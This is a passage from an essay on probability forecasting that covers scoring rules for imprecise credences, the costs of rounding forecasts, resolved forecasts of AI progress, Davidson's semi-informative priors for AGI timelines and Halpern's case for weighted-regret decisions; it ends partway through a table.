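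These results could be evidence against imprecise credences, since a forecaster who wants a good score often does better with a single number. The philosopher Jason Konek instead sees the lack of a strictly proper score as an inherent feature of imprecision. This seems reasonable, because choosing a report is a decision, and the best decision often depends on which of a person's distributions is used, as it did with the haulage firm's depots. In practice, though, it is hard to learn from experience whose ranges to trust without a good score.

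### Scores that include a decision rule

Every way around these results adds something to determine which report is best when the forecaster's distributions disagree. Konek's scores use the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst expected values. The weight reflects the person's attitude to uncertainty. A bold haulage firm that gave the best case a weight of 0.8 would value the depots at €3,000 and build them. A firm that weighted the two cases equally would value them at −€7,500 and wait.

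Applying the weight to scores lets the forecaster rank all her possible reports. But a score designed for forecasters with one attitude may not suit those with a different attitude. If two people with the same evidence get different scores, the difference may reflect how bold they are rather than how much they know.

The computer scientists Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson (2024) consider a forecast user who always prepares for the worst case. They focus on calibration, or how well forecasts match the frequency of events. For single numbers, calibration and a good score under a proper rule go together, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that the two goals can conflict for imprecise forecasts. According to Singh and colleagues, an honest report is one of the best under Fröhlich and Williamson's score, but other reports can score equally well.

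Singh and colleagues also involve the decision maker, but allow for other attitudes. They pay the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the decision maker's results. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision maker will combine her set, she may have no reason to report all of it. For example, if the firm always averages the two ends, "0.15 to 0.5" and "0.325" lead to the same decision and the same pay. The same problem arises with every rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it never reverses a ranking that holds under every distribution in the set.

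In their solution, the firm chooses the rule at random after it receives the report. It announces only that it will draw a weight from 0 to 1 for the lower end, with every weight possible, and then act on the weighted average of the two ends. If it draws 0.9, the honest range of 0.15 to 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.185. If it draws 0.2, the same range gives 0.43.

The forecaster evaluates the result by applying the same weight to her own set, so she wants the firm to act on 0.185 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Only the report "0.15 to 0.5" gives the right number for every weight. If her pay depends on the Brier score and all weights are equally likely, reporting 0.325 instead worsens her expected score by about 0.010.

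The scheme works only if she lets the firm's random weight determine how she combines her own distributions. If she instead evaluates her reports under any one distribution in her set, and keeps it whatever weight the firm draws, "0.325" has a better expected score than the honest range, by the same 0.010. The scheme therefore avoids the impossibility result by changing the standard for comparing reports. A forecaster who thinks that nothing justifies weighting her distributions has little reason to accept randomly drawn weights.

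The scheme also works only if small differences in the probability change the decision. If the firm can only build or wait, it waits whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.35, so her pay gives her no reason to distinguish the two.

### Calibration for ranges

Another option is to ignore incentives and check the ranges against what happened. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines single-number forecasts as calibrated for a group of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, ten forecasts of 0.3 are calibrated if three of the events happen.

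Imprecise calibration is a weaker requirement. The number of events that occur must be at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. If the haulage firm gives each of ten treaties a range of 0.15 to 0.5, the sums are 1.5 and 5, so its forecasts pass if governments sign two to five of the treaties.

This is useful to someone who faces many similar decisions. Suppose the firm builds depots at all ten borders. It gains €60,000 at each border with a treaty and loses €40,000 at each border without one. If its forecasts are imprecisely calibrated, its total result will be between a loss of €250,000 and a gain of €100,000, and a cautious firm can plan for the loss.

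However, as Höltgen notes, someone who always forecasts "0 to 1" always passes. From ten such forecasts, the firm learns only that its result will be between a loss of €400,000 and a gain of €600,000, which it already knew. Someone who gives single numbers can also pass without much skill by forecasting 0.3 for every treaty, but they must at least get the average right, while "0 to 1" requires no knowledge. Imprecise calibration can therefore show that ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, but never that they are too wide. Comparing forecasters also requires deciding how much to reward a narrow range, which the definition doesn't specify.

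### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact numbers contain information that vaguer statements lose. They begin with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Foreign policy analysts often defend vague wording by arguing that world politics is too complex for exact numbers to be meaningful.

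To test this, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. A total of 1,832 people made these forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the rounding worsened the Brier scores.

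The numbers of bins match the language that intelligence analysts use. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows the average increase in the Brier score.

| Group | Original score | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
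|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage increases are so large partly because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins changes the forecast to 25% and the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The median increases for superforecasters were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%. With seven bins, rounding made superforecasters' scores about 2% worse even for forecasts close to 50%.

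The choice of bins also matters. US intelligence guidelines from 2015 use seven bins that are narrower near 0% and 100%. Rounding forecasts to these bins increased the average score by only 0.7% for all forecasters and 6.1% for superforecasters.

The Brier formula explains much of the overall pattern. If a well-calibrated forecaster believes p and rounds it to q, her expected loss from rounding is (q − p)². When forecasts are spread evenly, the average loss therefore grows with the square of the bin width. Going from seven bins to three should multiply it by about 5.4, and going from three to two by 2.25. For all forecasters together, the actual multiples were about 6.2 and 2.7.

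People who were more accurate, or who answered more questions, gained more from precision. So did those randomly assigned to work in teams or take an hour's training in probability. Education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference once the researchers took accuracy into account. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins.

This is strong evidence that exact numbers contain useful information about short-term political questions. It is weaker evidence about how words compare with numbers, because every forecaster used numbers and the researchers rounded them afterwards. The participants were also volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but say their data can't show what happens over several years.

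### Precise numbers with a stated resilience

Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, based partly on this evidence, recommends that someone whose best guess is 0.37 say 0.37, however unsure they are, and add how far they expect it to move. For example, a forecaster might give a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and say that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points.

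This keeps the estimate separate from the warning about it. If she said only "roughly 10%", readers wouldn't know how rough she meant. Rounding errors can also carry over into later calculations. If a charity multiplies the famine risk by other estimates to value a relief programme, using 10% instead of 12% makes the result one-sixth too low. She can also test her statement about five more hours by doing the extra work and seeing how far her estimate moves.

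As Lewis reads the studies, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points harmed superforecasters but did no detectable harm to ordinary forecasters. That could mean most people's last digit is just noise, but Lewis thinks the harm to ordinary forecasters was probably real and too small to detect. The Brier formula supports this. Rounding to the nearest ten points worsens a well-calibrated forecaster's score by about 0.0008 on average, roughly half a percent of the average score in the tournament, and a study of 380 questions could easily miss a difference that small.

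Lewis argues that if a decision seems too fragile to trust because it would change between 10% and 12%, that is a good reason to investigate further. If there is no time to do so, the unrounded estimate is still a slightly better guide. Lewis accepts that sometimes neither the precision nor the investigation is worth the effort, as when telling a friend that you'll be back in about a quarter of an hour.

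Defenders of imprecise credences have a more basic reply. They can say that rounding doesn't test their view, because it replaces one precise forecast with another. With two bins, 0.9 becomes 0.75, but someone whose range is 0.5 to 1 doesn't have a credence of 0.75. Friedman and colleagues justify using midpoints by pointing out that if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. But assuming that the values are equally likely means adopting a distribution over the range, which a person with an imprecise credence declines to do. If a tournament required a single number, she could enter her best guess without believing it in the way a precise forecaster would.

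This reply is correct about what the study tested, but the results still count against very wide ranges on questions like these. When superforecasters could justifiably say 2%, someone who said "0 to 50%" would have left out available information. The results don't show that a forecaster with a narrow range, such as 0.11 to 0.13, should have said exactly 0.12.

### Forecasts about AI

Researchers can't repeat this study for long-range questions about AI. It takes roughly a thousand resolved questions to distinguish events that happen 12% of the time from those that happen 10% of the time, and the arrival of transformative AI will provide only one outcome, perhaps decades from now. But some forecasts about AI over a few years have resolved, and they give some idea of how accurate people's single-number forecasts were.

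In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Some of the AI questions were about three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

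| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, 2.3% for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% gets 0.84, while 50% would have scored 0.25. But the four failures aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lie behind all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated one was likely to underestimate the others.

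Ranges wouldn't necessarily have done better. A range based on the disagreement between the two groups would have given the gold medal a probability of 0.023 to 0.086, which is still very unlikely. To allow properly for what happened, a forecaster needed either a much wider range or a single distribution that gave more probability to fast progress.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. This makes it risky to correct long-range forecasts by assuming that people always expect too little change.

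Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the formula that continued the trend.

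Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right for AI research tasks and difficult mathematics, and fairly close for using a computer and fixing software. It was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. One likely reason is that some respondents judged the test to be hard instead of extending the existing trend.

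*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its later questions was about the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey that included this question. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

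An earlier survey in the series asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, the same institute's forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and disputes the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish". Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The median forecasts could still prove right, since they were about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them, but AI got close sooner than they suggest.

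Long-range opinions have changed less than one might expect from these results. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Their views may be stable because they have a lot of evidence for them, but people can also be slow to change a view when they have very little evidence.

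The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. So far, then, the tournament provides no support for improving long-range forecasts by giving more weight to people who did well on short-range ones. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and experts gave it 9%.

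## A single prior over AI timelines

Davidson's 2021 report forecasts AGI from a single, carefully chosen prior. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether AGI existed yet, and asks what that person should believe at the start of 2021. This person would know how scientific fields usually fare, but nothing about what AI systems could do. The forecast runs to the end of 2036 so that readers can compare it with Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast of transformative AI within 20 years.

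### Sixty-four failures

Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession and treats each calendar year as a trial. The years from 1957 to 2020 give 64 trials and no successes, so the probability of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the probability for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is about 0.80, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

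Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have been too optimistic in 1956, when the field began. With no trials yet, the rule gives the first year a 1/2 chance of success. The probability that the first ten years all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so anyone using the rule then would have been 91% sure of AGI within a decade. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The early optimism also inflates the forecast for 2036, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived already.

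Davidson's other objection is that the 91% depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice.

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The right-hand column shows that trial length hardly affects the forecast made in 2020. The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed this out in the comments on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Davidson agreed, but replied that trial length stops mattering only after so many failures that Laplace's rule would have implied that AGI was almost certain to arrive by then. Sempere also noted that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference were very optimistic, expecting ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. Davidson accepted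 this as a reason for a higher starting probability, but not one as high as 50%.

Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares Laplace's rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We can make a better guess because we know how long other buildings last. *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, replies that someone who had never seen a building could hardly do better than this guess. Both points seem right, so the disagreement is about whether a forecaster knows of anything similar enough to AGI to learn from. Davidson thinks so, and calls the resulting prior "semi-informative".

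### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's calculation but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | Laplace's rule, as applied above | Davidson's choices |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 to 1, usually 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | Usually 1956, sometimes around 2000 |
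| Trial | One year | One year, or a fixed percentage increase in research or computation |

The first-trial probability is the chance that the first unit of effort would have produced AGI. Write it as 1/N, and write v for the number of virtual successes. The prior then contains vN virtual trials in total, of which v are successes. After n real failures:

probability that the next trial succeeds = v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

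With one virtual success, this is 1/(N + n). The probabilities for successive trials cancel as they did for Laplace's rule, so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With 64 failures and 16 years to go, this comes to 16/(N + 79).

| First-trial probability | Calculation for 2036 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 16/1,079 | 1.5% | 7% |
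| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81 | 20% | 55% |

The 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 under Davidson's central value. In this model, the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success can lower a very high forecast but can't justify a very low one. To reach a forecast of about 1%, someone would have had to think in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 implies an even chance of success within 999 years.

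Davidson avoids the problem with trial length by choosing the length and the first-trial probability together. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. That means a first-trial probability of 1/181 if trials last a year, and 1/2,161 if they last a month. Both give a 6.2% probability of AGI by 2036.

### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by estimating how often similar projects succeed within some period, then solving for the probability that matches. The reference class he trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 major achievements in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because he picked only successes, he discounts this record and gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. Setting 100/(N + 99) equal to 0.25 gives an N of about 300.

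Two other reference classes set upper limits. One is technology that transforms work and society, for which Davidson counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He assumes that the chance of such a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which is much faster now than it used to be. This gives a chance of between 1/130 and 1/40 for 1957, depending on how one measures progress. The chance of AGI should be lower, since AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society.

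The other limit comes from a consistency check. If scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and a forecaster gives each the same prior as AGI, the forecaster may expect far more breakthroughs than usually occur. Davidson calculates that expecting fewer than 0.5 such breakthroughs in a decade limits the first-trial probability to 1/100, and expecting fewer than 0.25 limits it to 1/300.

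Under the stricter version of the consistency check, Davidson's central value is the highest allowed, and the limit of 1/130 rules out the top of his range. He treats all these limits as merely suggestive and combines them by judgment. He also thinks someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Dividing or multiplying 1/300 by three changes the forecast for 2036 to 1.6% or 8.9%, so varying this judgment alone produces nearly all of his range for calendar-year trials.

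The number of virtual successes matters less. Davidson chooses it by asking how far 50 failures should lower a starting chance of 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes the chance falls to 1/600, which seems too large a drop, and with ten it falls only to 1/105, which seems too small. One virtual success gives 1/150. Using half a virtual success instead, as the Jeffreys prior does, lowers the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

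The start date has a similarly small effect at 1/300. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, which raises the forecast to 4.8%. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally would reduce the forecast to 0.2%. If each year instead counts in proportion to its technological progress, the period before 1956 adds only about 140 trials, and the forecast is 3.1%.

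### Counting researchers or computation

A year in which ten people work on AI shouldn't count as much as a year in which thousands do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research effort so far. He starts from a standard economic model, in which A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ and φ are constants:

rate of increase of A = δ × L × A^φ

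If φ is less than 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, A is proportional to a power of the total researcher-years to date. Each 1% increase in total research then raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumes that each such rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

To keep the 1/300, he needs to know how much research counts as a typical year. The research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he treats growth of 4.3% as one trial. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, which makes about 2.5 trials a year. That is roughly 160 failures by the end of 2020 and 40 more trials by the end of 2036:

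40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 8%

The faster growth adds both failures and chances of success, but at 1/300 the extra chances have the larger effect. Estimates of the growth rate ranged from 3% to 21%, which would give forecasts from about 3% to 11%.

Davidson's third kind of trial is an increase in the most computation anyone has used to train one AI system. To compare research with computation, he uses an analysis by OpenAI. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, while total research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, so a trial is an increase in computation of about 23%.

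Davidson starts counting trials from the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 for about $4.6 million, spending was 4.6 million times higher and computation was 100 billion times cheaper. He counts the combined increase in computation as about 193 failed trials. If computation becomes another 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run costs $100 million, he counts about 37 more trials, which give a 7% chance of AGI by then. If the largest run costs $100 billion, the chance is 13%.

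Davidson's central estimate for computation is higher still, at 15%, mainly because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting failures much later. One assumes that AGI was impossible until a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. It also assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. Training runs had passed the two-week mark only recently, so this version counts few failures.

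The central forecast is therefore 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on whether one counts years, researchers or computation. Davidson links the three measures carefully, so this isn't the arbitrary sensitivity he criticised in Laplace's rule. The higher figures reflect information about how fast AI research was growing, but they depend on further assumptions, such as an exchange rate taken from a single task.

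### How the average comes to 8%

Davidson combines these versions in one prior. In the central case, he gives 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updates on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, which shifts weight away from versions that made AGI by then more likely. At 1/300, the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 82% under the calendar-year version and 65% under the researcher version. It was 100% under the assumption that AGI is impossible, so the weight on impossibility rises from 10% to about 13%. The weighted average probability of AGI by 2036 is 7.5%, which Davidson rounds to 8%.

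For the low estimate of 1%, Davidson uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out computation, and gives impossibility a 20% weight. For the high estimate of 18%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late start dates. For 2100, the three estimates are 5%, 20% and 35%. He sets the weights by intuition.

An appendix explains why the weights have to change as the failures accumulate. Suppose you think it equally likely that a button makes a sound half the time and that it never does. If you keep both weights at 50%, you give each press a 25% chance of a sound, so you should be 58% sure of hearing one within three presses. But you are also 50% sure it never makes a sound. Davidson initially thought updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind because of arguments like this.

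### If AGI might be impossible

Allowing for impossibility has a surprising effect on Laplace's rule. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a credence of 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the probability of 64 failures in a row was only 1/65. The updated credence that AGI is impossible is therefore:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/65) = 0.94

Only 6% is left for Laplace's rule, so the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 1.1%. In his reply to Sempere, Davidson gave slightly different figures, 92% and 1.6%, but the direct calculation gives 94% and 1.1%.

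If the same person had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the failures would have surprised them much less. Their credence that AGI is impossible would have risen only to 29%, leaving a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who initially thought AGI was much harder would therefore now be more confident that it will arrive soon. This is odd but correct, because the failures nearly rule out Laplace's rule but are only weak evidence against the more cautious prior.

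The length of a trial also matters again once there is any serious alternative to Laplace's rule, and this arbitrary choice can change the forecast by a factor of 20. With the same 20% credence in impossibility, Laplace's rule gives 2.1% by 2036 for two-year trials, 1.1% for one-year trials and 0.1% for one-month trials. Sempere was right that the length makes little difference if Laplace's rule is the only hypothesis.

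### Does the chance stay constant?

The model assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Taken literally, this means AGI was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2020. Each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance, so the estimate is highest in the first year.

To test how much the assumption of a constant yearly chance matters, Davidson also modelled AGI as a combination of several independent achievements, each with its own prior. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. In this model, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises, and overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which researchers must complete the steps in order gave similar results after a few decades. Davidson concludes that the inputs affect his forecast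 much more than the assumption of a constant chance does.

This is a good defence, but it works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements remain. If one remains and she applies Laplace's rule to it, her forecast for 2036 is 20%. If three remain and she applies the rule to each, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Assuming a constant chance does little harm for the person in isolation since 1956, but anyone who can look at actual AI systems has evidence that the model leaves out, and that evidence could matter more than everything the model includes.

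### How far the inputs can be trusted

Sempere also suspected that Davidson had counted the failures twice. The model lowers the chance of AGI for every failed year, but perhaps people describe AGI as "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work hadn't produced it. In that case, the failures had already lowered the first-trial probability. Davidson replied that AGI would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. Anyone choosing a prior in 2021 would probably struggle to rule this out.

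The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before it came out. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them. The complaint has some force, because few readers would guess from the 15% for computation that half the weight is on late start dates. However, Davidson's published summary lists the main inputs, and an online tool lets readers change them. Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, objected to using a single probability distribution at all.

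Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, identifies the reference classes and the upward adjustments for researchers and computation as the most important parts of the framework. These parts also have the weakest support. The mathematics is simple and easy to check, but correct mathematics doesn't make a doubtful first-trial probability more reliable.

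Davidson suggested testing the method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying the method to each, and checking whether the forecasts were well calibrated. Good calibration would give some reason to trust the method for AGI, although AGI might still be much harder than the technologies on the list.

### The same prior in December 2026

Suppose that nobody has built AGI, by Davidson's demanding definition, by the end of 2026. There are then 70 failed years, and the 1/300 prior gives the ten years from 2027 to 2036 a probability of:

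10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 = 2.6%

At the end of 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%. It has fallen since then almost entirely because fewer years remain. At the end of 2020, the probability of AGI within ten years would have been 2.7%, and six more years without AGI barely change that ten-year figure. The prior now implies an even chance of AGI by 2395.

Davidson's weighted estimate is higher because it also counts researchers and computation. Davidson calculated in advance that the estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025. If there is none by the end of 2028, the estimate will be about 4%.

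With calendar-year trials, each year without AGI lowers the estimated yearly chance, and nothing short of AGI can raise it. The forecast for 2036 would be 2.6% whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or a great deal. Counting researchers and computation helps only a little, because they measure the inputs to AI research rather than its results.

In 2021, Davidson said he expected the omission to make his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. By 2026, it is more likely to make them too low. He offered the result as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, so the change doesn't show that his calculation was wrong. But it does mean that neither the 2.6% nor even the 8% is now suitable as a complete forecast.

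### Forecasts that include progress in AI

Forecasters who take AI's capabilities into account give much higher probabilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The median had once been 50 years away. Nearly 2,000 people had contributed to the forecast, which uses four conditions to define AGI rather than Davidson's definition.

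Opinion has also moved quickly. 80,000 Hours describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, then a sudden shift in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses the evidence behind the change, including AI companies' soaring revenue, METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can do, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, and signs that AI may be starting to build itself. It also covers AI's difficulties in running a business and four reasons why AGI might still be a long way off.

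At the start of 2026, Davidson's 1/300 prior gave AGI by the end of 2033 a probability of 8/376, or 2.1%. For conditionalisation to raise this to Metaculus's 50%, the evidence would have to be 46 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That is a lot, but not absurd for six years of rapid progress. However, the Metaculus forecasters didn't reach their figure this way, and their definition of AGI may be easier to meet.

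The choice of prior would matter even with evidence that strong. The same factor of 46 would take someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 to 26%, and someone who started with 1/100 to 69%.

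## Sets of probabilities applied to transformative AI

A forecaster who doubts that one prior can capture what people know about AGI could keep several priors separate instead of averaging them. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who helped devise the weighted regret rule, recommended this when he reviewed a draft of Davidson's report.

### Halpern's review

Davidson's draft put the probability of AGI by 2036 at between 1% and 17%, with a central estimate of about 7%. Halpern called it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. He thought the estimate was probably as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single number, but he disagreed with that goal. Like other critics of precise credences, he argued that a single probability measure can't distinguish a fair coin from one whose bias is unknown. Davidson considered several priors, but then weighted them and merged them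 into one. Halpern objected that this loses the information about how confident the forecaster is.

A final forecast of 7% looks the same whether every prior gives 7% or the priors range from 1% to 17%. But Davidson's full model still contains the separate priors, and their weights determine how far new evidence would move the forecast. This information is lost only when someone bases a decision on the 7% alone, as the rule of maximising expected value allows.

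Halpern cared most about decisions. He didn't find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself, and thought the main gap in Davidson's draft was that it didn't connect the forecast to a choice. He proposed keeping the priors as a weighted set and using weighted regret to make decisions. He also asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on the stated range.

Davidson agreed that merging the priors is appropriate only for someone who maximises expected value. He had merged them to start with the simplest version of the analysis. Comparing decision rules would have been a much more ambitious project, because he would have needed a list of possible actions and an estimate of how well each would turn out if AGI arrived at different times.

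### Davidson's example

In his reply, Davidson gave a small example of how the rules can disagree. Someone must decide whether to invest in AI safety research.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

She has five probability measures with equal weight. One assigns probability 1 to AGI being near, and the other four assign probability 1 to it being far away. Averaging them gives a probability of 1/5 that AGI is near, so investing has an expected value of 3/5. Not investing is worth 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest.

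Under the regret rule, she invests. If she invests and AGI is far away, she gets 0 when she could have had 1, so her largest regret is 1. If she doesn't invest and AGI is near, she gets 1 when she could have had 3, so her largest regret is 2. Davidson describes the regret rule as cautious, because it guards against the case in which she should have prepared and didn't.

The four measures that put AGI far away are identical in this example. If she counts them as one opinion, the average rises to 1/2, investing is worth 1.5, and maximising expected value also favours investing. The regret rule gives the same answer however many times she lists an opinion. That is an advantage if the four measures repeat one argument, but a drawback if they come from four independent lines of evidence, because their agreement should then affect her decision.

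The choice that minimizes the largest regret also depends on the weights. Suppose the other four measures keep a weight of 1 and the "near" measure has a lower weight, w. The largest weighted regret is then 1 for investing and 2w for not investing, so she stops investing once w falls below 1/2. A single year without a major breakthrough could be enough to cause this. If the "near" measure assigned such a year a probability of 0.4 and the others assigned it 0.9, w would fall from 1 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

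Real forecasters are rarely certain that AGI is near or far. If a measure gives "near" a probability of p, the expected regret is 1 − p for investing and 2p for not investing. The table shows three sets of five equally weighted measures. In each set, the average probability of "near" is 0.2.

| "Near" under one measure | "Near" under the other four | Largest regret from investing | Largest regret from not investing | Choice |
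|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Invest |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Invest |
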